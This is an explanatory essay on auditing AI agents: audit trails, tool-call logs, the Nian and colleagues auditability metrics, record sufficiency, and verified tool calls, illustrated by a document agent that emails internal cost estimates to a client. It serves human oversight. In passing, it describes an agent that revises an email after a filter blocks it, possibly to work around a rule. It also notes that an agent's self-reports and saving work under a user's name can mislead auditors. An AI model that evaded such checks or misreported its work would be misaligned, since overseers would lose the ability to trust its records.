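# Auditing the actions of AI agents: reviewable records and self-tagged steps

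## What an audit of an AI agent has to answer

An AI agent is a system built on a language model that carries out a task by choosing and taking actions through software tools. A chatbot asked to summarise some files returns text, whereas an agent may open the files itself, write the summary, save it and email it to somebody. The saved file and the sent email are side effects, meaning changes that an action makes outside the agent, and they remain after the agent has stopped. Auditing an agent means working out afterwards, from whatever evidence it left, what it did, whether it did it properly and who had allowed it. Accountants have long asked such questions about business transactions, and computer security specialists have asked them about users for decades. Answering them for agents involves some additional difficulties.

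### How a run works

A language model on its own only produces text. A second program, the harness, turns it into an agent by running the model and executing the actions specified in the model's output. The harness usually also writes the record of the run, which is whatever someone keeps for later reading. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls roughly this layer "scaffolding".

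The run is a loop. The harness gives the model the user's instruction and a list of available tools. The model responds with text and often a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to run a function with named arguments. To send an email, for example, the call might name a mail function and supply a recipient, a subject and a body. The email is sent only if the harness executes the call. Whether it executes or refuses the call, the harness adds the result to the model's next input, writes an entry in the record, and runs the model again. The loop ends when the model responds without a tool call or when the harness reaches a limit on time or money. Each unit of the run, such as a passage of text or a tool call, counts as a step.

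The gap between proposing and executing an action is a useful place to check or record it, because the whole request is available and nothing has happened yet. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) describe a program they built that sits in this gap and allows each call, blocks it or holds it for a human reviewer. Across 1,000 consecutive calls, it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to respond. The developers measured their own software, but the delay would still be small compared with the model's response time if the true figure were several times higher.

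Suppose an employee at a firm asks a document agent to summarise a folder of project files and email the summary to a client. The agent lists the folder, opens six files, writes a page of text and sends it. This takes eight tool calls, with some passages of text in between. The next morning the client replies that the summary contains the firm's internal cost estimates.

Nian and colleagues draw three questions from much the same story: what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. A fourth question worth adding is whether the work was correct, which is separate from whether it was permitted. The summary might give the wrong delivery date in an email that everyone was happy for the agent to send, or it might be flawless and go to somebody with no right to read it.

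In the case of the cost estimates, the auditor first needs to establish which files the agent opened, what text it sent, and to which address. To check correctness, the auditor compares the summary with the folder and with what the employee asked for. To check permission, the auditor needs to know whether anyone entitled to do so had agreed to this client receiving this content. The agent's access to the mail system isn't enough to show that. Responsibility is the hardest of the four questions to sort out, because the employee chose the folder, a colleague left the cost file in it, an administrator connected the agent to email, and the model picked out the figures. One or more of them could be responsible.

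### Auditing, monitoring and debugging

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to make accountability possible. Auditing means reconstructing the system's behaviour from that evidence and judging it. They divide auditability into five conditions, from recoverable actions to protection against silent changes. Under their definition of accountability, the wrong delivery date would count as a violation only if a written policy covered it.

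An auditor also needs a question precise enough to answer. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) requires a claim to specify four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes them, and the rule for deciding the claim. "The document agent behaved well in September" meets none of these requirements. "Every email it sent in September went to an address on version 3 of the approved list, going by the mail server's log" nearly meets them all. Even then, a lost record can leave the claim undecidable, which is a valid verdict but does not clear the agent.

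Monitoring takes place while the agent is running, to catch trouble in time to intervene, and it does not need a stored record. Chan and colleagues compare it to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message instantly without anyone keeping the conversation. When they wrote, some cloud providers already offered certain customers language models with live checks for abuse but no logging. A firm that relied on such a service and kept no records itself could have excellent monitoring and still have nothing to audit later. Monitoring can also catch only problems that a program or a person can recognise on the spot. A filter could easily stop an email to an unknown address, but it would have more trouble with cost estimates that look like any other figures in a project summary.

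Nian and colleagues argue that even a firm with good blocking needs audits, because a blocked action still needs an explanation, an allowed one still needs a trace, and when a human overrides a block, somebody will want to know who it was. This seems right, since the email in the example got through and would have got through most filters.

Debugging logs outlast the run, but developers choose what to record based on what will help them explain a software failure, such as prompts, tool names, error messages and timings. If the log omits who approved the email and for whom the agent was acting, more entries of the same kind won't help the auditor find out. TechTarget, a trade publication, makes a related point about dashboards, which can show that an agent completed a step but cannot prove that it should have.

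Nian and colleagues assert that in most deployed agent systems nobody can answer their three questions with confidence. Their evidence is a scan of the code of six open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 64 per cent of them cases where a tool accepts unchecked input from the model. The assertion may well be true, but the scan doesn't establish it, because it used security weaknesses as a proxy for missing evidence and covered no commercial deployments.

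### The audit trail before agents

Firms that kept their records on paper didn't have to design an audit trail, because they needed the paperwork anyway. Davis (1968), in *Auditing & EDP*, a handbook for accountants dealing with electronic data processing, describes the trail as the chain of documents, journals, ledgers and worksheets that let an auditor follow a transaction forward into a total, or break a total back down into its transactions. Davis thought "inquiry trail" would be a better name, since managers used it every day to answer customers and colleagues, far more than auditors did.

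Before computers, bookkeeping produced a list of transactions as a by-product. With computers, a firm had to ask its programmers for that list and pay for it. A master file could hold an account's current balance with no trace of the amounts behind it, and staff could key in a transaction without a source document. Davis reprints guidance from 1964 in which the US Internal Revenue Service concluded that tracing a transaction from source to result may be impossible unless the system's designers have provided for it. Davis also thought that writers on the subject had exaggerated the changes, which came slowly. Under the guidance, a firm did not have to print every transaction as it went through, provided that its system could reconstruct the transaction later.

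In 1983 the US Department of Defense's computer security centre published criteria for evaluating trusted computer systems. *A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems* (National Computer Security Center, 1987) quotes their objective for auditing, which is that records must be detailed enough to trace an event to the individual or process that took the action or "on whose behalf the actions were taken". The last phrase fits the document agent fairly well, because the agent acts for an employee who never presses send.

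A decade later, NIST's *Audit Trails* (1997), a bulletin from the US standards institute, said an event record should normally specify the time, the user ID, the program or command, and the result. For email, it suggested recording the sender, recipient, and length of each message. It also warned that a reviewer can learn little from a command recorded without its parameters. The entry for deleting a log file, which may be an attempt to hide something, would look the same as the entry for deleting a personal file, which probably isn't.

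If the firm had followed this advice exactly, its record would show that at 16:12 the agent, running under the employee's ID, sent the client a message of a certain length, and that the mail system accepted it. That would answer part of the first question, but the record would not show where the cost estimates came from or whether anyone had agreed to release them.

### What agents change

The older records needed little detail because a fixed program turned the command into the result. A payroll program follows the same instructions every month, and an auditor can learn what it does by reading them or running test cases. The document agent chose which files to open and what to take from them, and no programmer had decided in advance that it would open the cost file. Its record therefore has to show how it got from the command to the result, because an auditor can't learn that from the program.

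Runs also vary. An agent given the same folder and instruction tomorrow may open the files in another order, skip one, or leave the costs out. Models commonly choose their words partly at random, and the folder, the tools or the model itself may have changed overnight. This undermines the 1964 concession, which let a firm discard the details of a transaction when its system could work them out again. A second run of an agent is a new event, so although it helps show what the agent tends to do, it is poor evidence of what the agent did the first time.

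An agent can also hand part of its task to other agents, for instance by calling copies of itself. Chan and colleagues observed in 2024 that no methods existed for determining when an agent has done so. In an example from Nian and colleagues, one agent passes a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on that calls an outside service. The log records the second agent's call but not the first agent's request. Similarly, the document agent might have had a helper agent read the six files and return a summary that kept the cost figures but dropped the heading "internal only". In the main agent's record, the figures would then look like ordinary project data.

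Finally, agents describe their own work. When the document agent finishes, it reports that it has summarised the folder and sent the summary to the client, and it may have written notes along the way on why it opened each file. The same model chose the actions and wrote this account, so although the account may be true, an auditor can't count it as independent evidence. The auditor still needs a separate record to check it against, just as they would check a treasurer's report against the bank statement.

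*Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that developers can design agents to produce detailed records automatically, which makes their actions in some respects easier to follow than a human's. It also warns that agents' inner workings are opaque, and that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for the usual ways of monitoring. A firm may therefore have a very long record of a run without anyone understanding what happened in it.

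In response, Chan and colleagues proposed identifiers that show which agent is acting, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They wanted logs from both the deployer, meaning the company that runs the agent for its users, and the providers of tools, such as a mail service. The deployer can see all of the agent's inputs and outputs, while a tool provider sees only the requests that reach it but may have a better view of their effects. Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options for discussion and did not test them. They also discussed the risk to privacy, since a full log of what an agent does for someone can amount to a log of that person's affairs.

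By 2026 the idea had wide backing. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, came out of a meeting in May of that year and had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on managing the risks of agents includes auditability among its ten principles, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a run and after it. Developers are to log inputs, tool calls with their parameters, outputs, outcomes and reasoning, including the plans that the agent rejected. Where several agents work together, the operator of the coordinating layer has to keep the trail coherent. The EU's AI Act will also require automatic event logs for high-risk systems. However, the companion report describes its findings as exploratory, and the document agent's employer still has to decide what to keep.

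How far an auditor can investigate the client's complaint depends on what evidence the run left and how its steps are labeled. The evidence determines whether the auditor can find an answer at all. Labels matter more as runs get longer, because a reviewer facing several thousand steps needs to know which were planning, which changed something and which were checks. The agent itself may supply those labels.

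## What counts as a reviewable artifact

A reviewable artifact is a stored item that a person who was not present can inspect to settle a stated question about an action. Whether an item qualifies therefore depends on the question. In the case of the client who complained about the cost estimates, the surviving evidence includes the client's copy of the email, the firm's project folder, and the harness's record of the run. The email establishes what text left the firm, but not which file the figures came from.

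A firm can apply this test before anything goes wrong. Someone writes down the question, lists the facts that could change the answer, and checks that the item holds all of them. For example, the answer to "Did the summary go only to the client?" depends on the recipient, copy and blind-copy fields. A log entry with the sender, subject, time, length and delivery status looks thorough but fails the test because it omits those fields.

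Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, developed a similar idea for automated decisions about people, such as who gets credit or welfare. They took it from English administrative law, which treats a decision as a process that starts before anyone decides and includes the consequences. In their view, the right record depends on who will review it and what that reviewer wants explained. They warn that too much information can leave a reader less informed, and that an incomplete record may lead a reader to look for the problem in the wrong place. For example, someone reading a log of the document agent's tool calls would see that the agent opened the cost file and might look no further, unaware that a colleague had left the file in the wrong folder.

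### What each kind of item can settle

The final output, here the email, shows what the recipient received. An auditor who also has the project files can check whether the summary is accurate. But the email can't show what else the agent did, such as emailing a second person.

A code diff lists the lines that differ between two versions of a program. It is good evidence of what a coding agent did, because the agent's job is to change code. A reviewer can see whether the agent touched the payment module, for example. The diff doesn't show whether the agent ran the tests or queried a live database. It may not even show that an agent made the change, since agents can save their work under a user's name.

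A tool-call entry shows what the agent asked for and what the tool returned, provided that it includes the arguments and the result. Log designers can easily leave out the arguments. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that a 2026 draft on agent identity from the IETF, an internet standards body, lists seven minimum audit fields, which include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. In *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited*, Yu (2026) proposes a reusable logging component for agents that should log tool calls with their parameters. The sample code, which is only an illustration, stores the time, session, function name and phase of each call but not the parameters, so a developer who copied it would not meet Yu's requirement.

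A snapshot is a copy of a folder, database or other system at one moment. Comparing snapshots from before and after a run shows what changed, including changes missing from the log. The comparison doesn't show who made the changes, and it misses anything that was changed and then changed back between the snapshots. An earlier snapshot also preserves evidence that may be gone by the time of the review, for example because a colleague has removed a file from the folder.

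A receipt is an entry written by the affected system, such as a mail server's record that it accepted a message for a given address. It is better evidence of the effect than the agent's log, which may show only that the mail function returned "success". The server can identify the account that sent the message, but perhaps not whether the agent or a person was using it.

The model's written reasoning establishes what the model wrote at the time. It can help an auditor decide where to look, but it is hard to determine whether the reasoning reflects what drove the action. The agent's closing summary establishes only what the agent told the employee, which matters if the employee relied on it.

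Approval entries are easy to misread. Suppose the record contains "approved, R. Patel, 16:10". Patel might have approved this email to this client, or the text without the attachment, or the agent's use of email in general. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, lists ten questions that the record of a decision should answer when the matter was not obvious. They cover:

- what someone asserted, and why it was still open
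- what material the decider considered
- who decided, and under which rule
- what status resulted, where it applies and for how long
- what that status does not establish
- what must stay true for it to hold
- whether anyone can repeat the decision, and where they can challenge it

Brandes argues for each of the ten questions by asking whether a reader could still explain the decision, see its limits, repeat it and challenge it if the record answered only the other nine. For Patel's approval, the question about what the status does not establish would probably have helped most. One short sentence, "This does not clear any cost figures for release", would have settled the client's complaint.

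A field can also be present but useless. Brandes made 164 faulty copies of three invented records, each with a single defect, and ran them through a schema check, which tests whether a record has the required parts. It rejected all 51 copies that lacked a required top-level part and none of the other 113, which included copies with emptied answers or contradictions. Brandes wrote the records and chose the defects, so the result shows that the weakness exists but doesn't measure how often it matters. In a small sample of real records, 18 of 25 statements that online platforms filed under EU law to explain why they had restricted content had no free text on why the item fell under the rule. A language model graded the statements and Brandes checked the grades, without an independent human coder.

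Brandes therefore separates conformance, which a program can check, from adequacy, which a reader has to judge. A record is adequate if its answers are specific enough to use. No check of the record alone can determine whether those answers are true.

### The parts of an audit verdict

Nian and colleagues approach the same problem from the other end and ask what a finished verdict would have to contain. They write the verdict as

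V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit and c is the context in which it happened. The Greek letter ν (nu) stands for the finding, comply or violate, under a stated policy. The component or chain of components responsible is r, and σ (sigma) is whatever protects the record against later changes.

Each slot needs its own kind of evidence, so the framework has five dimensions: action recoverability, lifecycle coverage, policy checkability, responsibility attribution and evidence integrity. Evidence integrity has four levels, from no protection to digital signatures.

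The need for context is the least obvious, and they illustrate it with an example. An agent queries customer records and sends an email, and the auditor can see both actions. But the record doesn't show that a policy check blocked the agent's first version of the email, or that the agent then changed the content and a person approved the second attempt. The auditor has a full account of the email that was sent but can't tell whether the agent followed the rules or worked around one. If the record included the missing steps, the auditor could compare the two versions and ask whether the person who approved the second knew about the first.

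The metrics treat a run as a sequence of steps, each with a type, an input, an output, a time and some context. Each entry in the record preserves certain fields about one or more steps. For any step s, the auditor pools the fields from every entry that covers it. The metrics then compare this pool, F̂(s), with what a complete record of the step would hold.

### A run of ten actions

In an invented example of a later job, the document agent lists a folder, and a helper agent opens three files for it. The main agent saves a draft and tries to email it to the client, but a filter blocks the message. The agent saves a revised draft, a manager approves it, and the agent sends it, then deletes the drafts with one call. Including the manager's approval, the run contains ten actions that some policy might cover.

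The harness logs eight events but misses the blocked attempt and the approval. To reconstruct an action, an auditor needs to know the tool, the arguments, the result and the time. The developers didn't want client text in the log, so the entries for the two saves, the email and the deletion contain only the tool and the time.

The run has seven phases (reading, drafting, the blocked attempt, revision, approval, delivery and clean-up), and the log labels the phase of each entry. The firm has four policies:

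- The agent opens files only inside the project folder.
- It sends no email at night.
- Every email goes to an address on the approved list.
- A person approves each external email before it goes.

To show who was responsible, the entries for the main agent's actions list the tool, the agent and the employee who started the job, but the entries for the helper's three file openings list only the tool and the helper.

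| Metric | Definition | Value in this run |
|---|---|---|
| Action coverage (ACR) | Share of policy-relevant actions with at least one field in the record | 8 ÷ 10 = 0.80 |
| Record fidelity (RF) | For each covered action, the share of needed fields that the record holds, averaged over covered actions | (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5) ÷ 8 = 0.75 |
| Lifecycle phase coverage (LPC) | Share of phases that an auditor can identify from the record | 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71 |
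| Gap burden (GB) | Total length of the phases missing from the record, in steps or time | 2 steps |
| Policy decidability (SPDR) | Share of policies for which the record yields "comply" or "violate" | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.50 |
| Attribution completeness (AC) | Share of policy-relevant actions with a full chain back to whoever started the work | 5 ÷ 10 = 0.50 |
| Attribution chain depth (ACD) | Average number of links recovered per policy-relevant action | (5 × 3 + 3 × 2) ÷ 10 = 2.1 |

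Record fidelity is the only one of these whose formula takes some unpacking. If S_cov is the set of covered actions and F_obs(s) the smallest set of fields that would let an auditor reconstruct the outward effect of s, then

RF = (1 ÷ |S_cov|) × Σ |F_obs(s) ∩ F̂(s)| ÷ |F_obs(s)|

with the sum running over the covered actions. Nian and colleagues keep coverage and fidelity apart because a log can do well on the first and badly on the second. Their example is a database call that appears in the log without its query or the data it returned.

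The metrics come in pairs for similar reasons. A record that lacks one of ten phases has a phase coverage of 0.9 whether that phase lasted one step or a thousand, so the gap burden is needed to distinguish these cases.

Averages can mislead, though. Suppose the agent also reads a thousand harmless files and the harness logs every reading in full. Action coverage and record fidelity both rise to 0.998, but policy decidability stays at 0.50 because reviewers still can't tell where the email went or whether a person approved it. Restoring only the email's arguments to the original run's record is the most useful change a firm could make, and it raises decidability to 0.75, but it raises fidelity only from 0.75 to 0.78.

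Most of these scores also depend on knowing what really happened. Calculating the coverage figure of 0.80 requires knowing that there were ten actions, but an auditor who has only the log sees eight. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that their metric for phases can't by itself distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, and they suggest that entry and exit markers may help. The metrics therefore suit tests in which the tester already knows the right answer, or audits with another record to compare against.

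In their definition, a run is auditable if its scores pass thresholds that the deployer sets for coverage, fidelity, phases, gaps, decidability, attribution and integrity. They offer no guidance on where to set the thresholds. By convention, a run with no policy-relevant actions scores 1 for coverage and fidelity.

### One missing field

Nian and colleagues generalize the effect of the missing recipient in their Proposition 1. For a policy π that a program could check, let F_π be the set of fields needed to check it, and let S_π be the non-empty set of steps whose records could supply those fields. If some field in F_π is missing from the record of every step in S_π, then π is undecidable. This follows because deciding π requires the pooled fields to include everything in F_π. With one missing, the record supports neither "comply" nor "violate".

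They say this "is not a deep result", but it has a large practical consequence. If the log leaves out recipients, the auditor can't check the approved list, the rule on external emails, a ban on writing to competitors, or a limit on messages per customer. Logging more emails without recipients doesn't help. Whoever chose the log's fields also determined which policies an auditor could check, possibly months earlier and without thinking about audits.

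The converse doesn't hold. If the agent sends ten emails and the log records the recipient of only one, the field is no longer missing from every step, so the proposition doesn't apply. But the auditor still can't show that the other nine emails complied. A firm should ask for the field on every relevant action, which is a stronger requirement than the one in the proposition.

The information needed also depends on the case. Suppose a policy lets a hospital send a patient's health information if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient has already consented. If the log shows the consent, the auditor can find that the hospital complied without knowing the purpose. An auditor who treated the purpose as a required field would have to call the case undecidable if the log omitted it.

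*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) handles a policy like this one better by treating every fact as true, false or unknown. Its algorithm checks as much of the policy as the log allows and returns a residual policy containing only the conditions still open. The paper proves that the algorithm always finishes, and that any fuller version of the log satisfies the residual policy exactly when it satisfies the original. This is more useful to an auditor than a result of "undecidable" because it identifies what still needs to be found out, such as whether the recipient was this patient's doctor.

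Garg and colleagues estimated how much of the 84 clauses about sending information in the US health privacy rule a program could check automatically. It could check every condition in 17 of the clauses and at least 80 per cent of the conditions in another 24. Many of the remaining conditions need a person's judgement, such as whether the hospital believed that a death was suspicious.

Proposition 1 holds if F_π contains only fields that the particular case requires. It covers only structural policies, which are rules that a program can check from recorded fields. "Do not send internal cost estimates to clients" is not yet a structural policy, but it becomes one if the firm labels its internal files and the record carries the label along with the text. The document agent's record did not carry the label.

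### Whether five dimensions are enough

Nian and colleagues argue that five dimensions are necessary and sufficient, because each slot in the verdict needs one and any proposed sixth either reduces to one of the five or is a constraint on audit design. They put timeliness under policy checkability because they have a metric for the delay between a violation and when someone can establish it from the record. They put interpretability largely under record fidelity. They count privacy as a constraint because it limits what a firm may collect.

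Given that form of verdict, the argument that all five kinds of evidence are necessary is fairly convincing. A log can be excellent on the other four and still lack the approvals that a policy check needs. It is harder to accept that the five are sufficient, because that depends on who chose the slots. Adding a slot for whether the work was correct would require a sixth kind of evidence, such as the original files and the employee's instructions. One could reasonably reply that correctness is outside the audit's purpose, but then the number five follows from the purpose chosen.

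Two of the reductions also look weak. The delay metric is not among the scores that must pass a threshold, so a system could count as auditable even if establishing a violation took ten years. Record fidelity counts the fields present and doesn't test whether anyone can read them. A log of a million entries with every field filled in would score 1 despite creating the overload that Cobbe and colleagues describe.

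The best candidate for a sixth dimension is access. Nian and colleagues' definition requires a system to expose its evidence, but none of their metrics measures whether it does. A vendor with perfect records could therefore get a perfect score on every metric while refusing to show those records to an auditor. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, by an overlapping group of researchers, later partly filled this gap by requiring that the records be obtainable from named writers. Nian and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no formal proof of completeness. Their framework works well as a list of things to look for, and an auditor should add access to it.

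### What the code scan measured

The 617 security findings mentioned earlier came from Agent Audit, the same group's program for examining source code without running it. The six projects included the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent. The program rated 269 of the findings (44 per cent) as critical and placed 134 in its highest confidence tier.

If a tool accepts unchecked input from the model, nobody can fully trust the record of what the tool did, and if agents don't authenticate each other, nobody can be sure which one was responsible for an action. Projects that fail at basic security are therefore unlikely to manage the harder job of producing good evidence of what their agents did.

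This is plausible, but a careless tool that runs any command the model gives it might still log every argument faithfully, and a secure tool might log nothing. Raw counts from scanners such as Agent Audit also need careful interpretation. When the group scanned OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with a later version of Agent Audit, it raised 680 findings and then classed 615 of them as likely false positives, mostly because OpenClaw trusts its extensions by design. A direct study of logging would give agents tasks in which the researchers know every action, compare the logs with what happened, and report coverage and fidelity. Nian and colleagues list the lack of an end-to-end audit among their limitations.

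They also propose something that developers could use straight away. The Auditability Card is a one-page disclosure with six questions:

- Which actions does the system record?
- Which phases does it cover?
- Which policies can a program check from the record?
- How far back does the chain of responsibility go?
- What protects the record from changes?
- What happens when logs are missing?

Their sample card describes Aegis, the tool-call checker mentioned earlier. Aegis records full arguments and outputs, and it treats blocked, pending and approved calls as separate states, so it would have kept the history of the blocked email. It captures only part of the chain when one agent delegates to another, and it has no built-in way to recover lost logs.

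A card like this would help a buyer compare products. It would help more if it listed the fields kept for each type of action, because a buyer can't tell from the sample answer on policies ("configurable structural rules") whether the log includes recipients.

### Plans, criteria and other intermediate work

Before sending the email, an agent may produce working material that the client never sees, such as a plan, notes on each file, or a list of what to leave out. Suppose the employee told the document agent to omit anything internal, and the agent wrote itself a list of internal topics. If the email still disclosed internal costs, either the list was missing costs or the agent ignored the list. The email would look the same in both cases, so an auditor can tell which happened only if the list was saved.

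Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens*, propose a data model for keeping such material. They distinguish it from the model's private reasoning, which they would not keep as maintained state. An intermediate artifact is a work product that a later person or agent can use, and they want it to have seven properties:

- It has a declared type.
- It has an internal structure.
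- Other steps can refer to it directly.
- It has versions.
- It lists what it depends on.
- The system knows whether it is the current version.
- Later steps can take it as input.

Each artifact's record must include its identity, family (the series of versions it belongs to), role, status, dependencies, history and content, as well as the scope in which it counts as current.

The model depends on the difference between two kinds of update. An additive update puts a new item beside the old ones, as when an agent writes notes on a seventh file. A superseding update replaces the current version of an item with a new one. In one example, a system is writing a memo on whether to expand telehealth (remote medical care) when a new requirement arrives that the first year must be budget neutral. The system replaces version 1 of the decision criteria with version 2. It then rebuilds the implementation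 plan, the recommendation and the memo, which all depend on the criteria, and leaves the evidence digest unchanged. Without the stored criteria, somebody would have had to patch the memo without knowing whether it still matched the plan.

Rosen and Rosen designed this mainly for revising work, and an auditor needs slightly different things from it. They say a superseded version may remain in the history for audit, but an auditor needs it to remain, because the agent acted on the version that was current at the time. They treat the time of creation as optional, but without it the auditor may not be able to tell which version that was. They also suggest that one-off tool logs can often stay inside the step that produced them. That makes sense for a memo, but if the tool sent an email, its log may be the best evidence available.

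Every stored draft adds to what a reviewer has to read, so not everything should be kept. Rosen and Rosen would keep an item separately if later steps are likely to use it, a person is likely to review it, or it is likely to change. For audits, it makes sense to also keep any item that a policy refers to or that someone approved. By this standard, the list of internal topics should be kept, but the agent's formatting drafts can be discarded.

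A summary or a fingerprint of an item is not always a good substitute for the item. *Transparency in Agentic AI*, a survey by Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), proposes a "Minimal Explanation Packet" containing a summary of the plan, tool inputs and outputs, and hashes of the evidence. A hash is a file's fingerprint, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if the file does. It can confirm that a file is the one the agent used, but only if somebody kept the file. A plan summary may leave out the line that matters. If a manager approves a plan and the agent then revises it, the firm needs both full versions, with their times, to know which one the manager agreed to.

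## Why a stored record does not show that the work was correct

Even if the firm had kept every plan, draft and email from the document agent's run, the client could still have received the wrong delivery date. Good records make such a mistake easier to find, but they don't prevent it. A reviewer has to establish several separate claims before concluding from the record that the agent did the work properly.

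Persistence, integrity, completeness and accuracy are properties of a record, whereas correctness and authorisation are properties of the action it describes. A record persists if it can still be inspected after the run, and has integrity if nobody has changed it since the harness wrote it. It is complete if every relevant action has an entry, and accurate if the entries match what happened. An action was correct if it achieved what the task required. It was authorised if somebody entitled to permit it had done so, at that time and for those arguments.

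| This holds | This fails | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | Integrity | The log is still on the server a year later, but an administrator has changed the recipient of one email. |
| Integrity | Completeness | Nobody has touched the log, but the harness never wrote an entry for an email that a filter blocked. |
| Completeness | Accuracy | Every email has an entry, but one entry reads "delivered" for a message that the client's server rejected. |
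| Accuracy | Correctness | The log shows exactly what the agent sent, which was a summary with the wrong delivery date. |
| Correctness | Authorisation | The summary is flawless, but nobody entitled to release it had agreed to send it to this client. |

One of these properties can also be present without the others, as when an agent does excellent work and leaves no record of it. An auditor therefore needs separate evidence for each property. A hash chain, which links entries so that later changes show up, is evidence of integrity but doesn't show whether the date was right. An accurate record of bad work is still valuable because it lets the auditor find out that the work was bad.

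### Archives, laboratories and research software

Archivists distinguish between whether a record is true and whether it is genuine. Duranti (1995), in *Reliability and Authenticity*, calls a record reliable if it can stand for the facts it is about, which depends on how people created it. A record is authentic if it is what it is claimed to be, which depends on how people transmitted and preserved it. A registrar who enters a false birth date creates an unreliable record, and the date remains false even if an archive keeps the register authentic for two centuries.

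ISO 15489, an international standard for records management, lists authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability as characteristics of a good record. A record can have all four even if the decision it documents was a bad one.

Laboratories that make or test medicines follow a list called ALCOA, which requires data to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. ALCOA+ adds complete, consistent, enduring and available. The UK medicines regulator said in its 2018 guidance on data integrity that the added words were for emphasis and did not change its expectations. "Enduring" and "accurate" are separate items because a laboratory can preserve a wrong reading. Even a record that meets the whole list may document a mistake. If a technician runs an unsuitable test and correctly records the reading, the entry is accurate, but the conclusion about the drug may be wrong.

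Computer scientists make a similar distinction for the software behind research papers. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, awards badges to software that is available, functional or reusable. *Agent-Based Software Artifact Evaluation* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turns the badge definitions into a detailed rubric that gives separate scores for whether the software runs and whether its output supports a claim in the research paper. Precomputed results don't count towards the functional badge, because a reviewer has to produce the output.

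Two of the researchers independently applied a draft of the rubric to 24 software packages. They agreed on 83.3 per cent of the decisions about availability, 74.2 per cent of the detailed scores and 54.2 per cent of the final badges. Some of the drop in agreement on badges occurred because each badge combines several scores, so disagreements add up. After clarifying the rules, the researchers reached full agreement on the same 24 packages. Still, the first attempt suggests that people agree more easily on whether software is available to download than on whether it does its job.

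### When a tool returns "success"

Suppose an agent has to record an invoice in a database. It calls the right tool with the invoice number and the amount, the tool returns "success", and the harness saves the call and the response. But the new database row contains the invoice number and no amount. The log entry is intact and accurately reproduces the tool's response, but it doesn't prove that the invoice was recorded correctly.

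Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by four things: the action a, the response r, the state of the world before the call, S, and the state afterwards, S′. A log normally contains a and r, but correctness depends on S′. They list four ways in which the response can mislead an agent about the state:

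- The server carries out the action, but the connection times out before the response arrives.
- The change has happened, but a read straight afterwards returns the old data.
- The server carries out only part of the action, and may still return a success code.
- Another program has changed the data since the agent last read it, so an action that looked valid fails.

After a timeout, an agent may repeat the call and send a customer the same message twice. The log would then show one failure and one success, which looks like a single message.

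The proposed remedy is a layer of code around the tool that checks a postcondition, C(S′), which equals 1 only if the new state S′ contains every expected effect. For the invoice, the row must exist and have the right invoice number and amount. A check that looked only for the row would have passed the faulty row. The check returns true, false or unknown, because reading the state too early can't show whether the action worked. The code repeats an action only if the check returns false. In an experiment with 300 simulated runs, this reduced duplicate actions and left the rate of completed tasks about the same.

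The paper also shows how easily a check can miss an error. In one of its two test tasks, the agent has to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message. The paper's postcondition for this task covers the account's status and activation time but not the message, so it would still be met if the agent sent three messages. The published algorithm also runs the check only when the tool's response is ambiguous, so it accepts a clear "success" from a tool that completed only half of an action.

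Tools that only read data can fail in a similar way, and they leave no changed state to inspect. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi sent queries with plausible mistakes to 15 public research services. Eleven responded to at least one mistake with a success code and a wrong or incomplete result. Often the service had ignored a filter because its name was slightly wrong. In the worst case, the service returned a count 691 times too large.

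Nothing in such a response gives the error away. Their program, SilentGuard, therefore sends extra queries to the same service and checks whether the numbers add up. Let N be the count that the service returns, F a list of conditions, C_k the last condition in the list, and F_<k the list without it. Then

N(F) + N(F_<k and not C_k) = N(F_<k)

For example, if a library holds 100 items from 2024 and 30 are in French, the remaining 70 must be in other languages. A service that ignores the language filter returns 100 for all three queries, so the counts for French and other languages add up to 200 instead of 100.

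Dip and colleagues gave seven openly available models counting tasks on a test service with built-in faults. They compared several ways of handling counts that failed a check.

| What the harness did | Wrong answers in faulty runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 74.0% |
| Attached a warning to the count | 70.1% |
| Attached a warning, with a prompt that allowed "cannot be determined" | 18.2% |
| Withheld the count | 1.7% |

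The result for warnings matters most to an auditor because a record may show that a number failed a check and that the agent then used it anyway. An auditor therefore can't assume that a logged check made any difference. On nine real services, after the researchers had changed one filter name in the documentation, SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8 to 21.3 per cent. However, it mostly gets the agent to decline to answer rather than give the right count, and it misses faults that leave the sums intact.

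Some silent failures are easier to spot, such as when a service returns a success code with an empty result. *ToolGate* (2026) describes a system that rejects tool calls and results if they break written conditions, and attributes 6.3 per cent of the rejections to this kind of failure. But an empty result can also be the right answer, so an auditor who finds one in a log may have to run the query again.

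### What a check of the end state misses

*Agentic Problem Frames* (2026), a proposal for designing agents, sets a general rule that a completed action does not confirm a change in the world. Confirmation has to come from feedback, such as an automatic message from another system or a user's explicit approval. The automatic message is usually better evidence that the change happened, because a user can approve a result without checking it closely.

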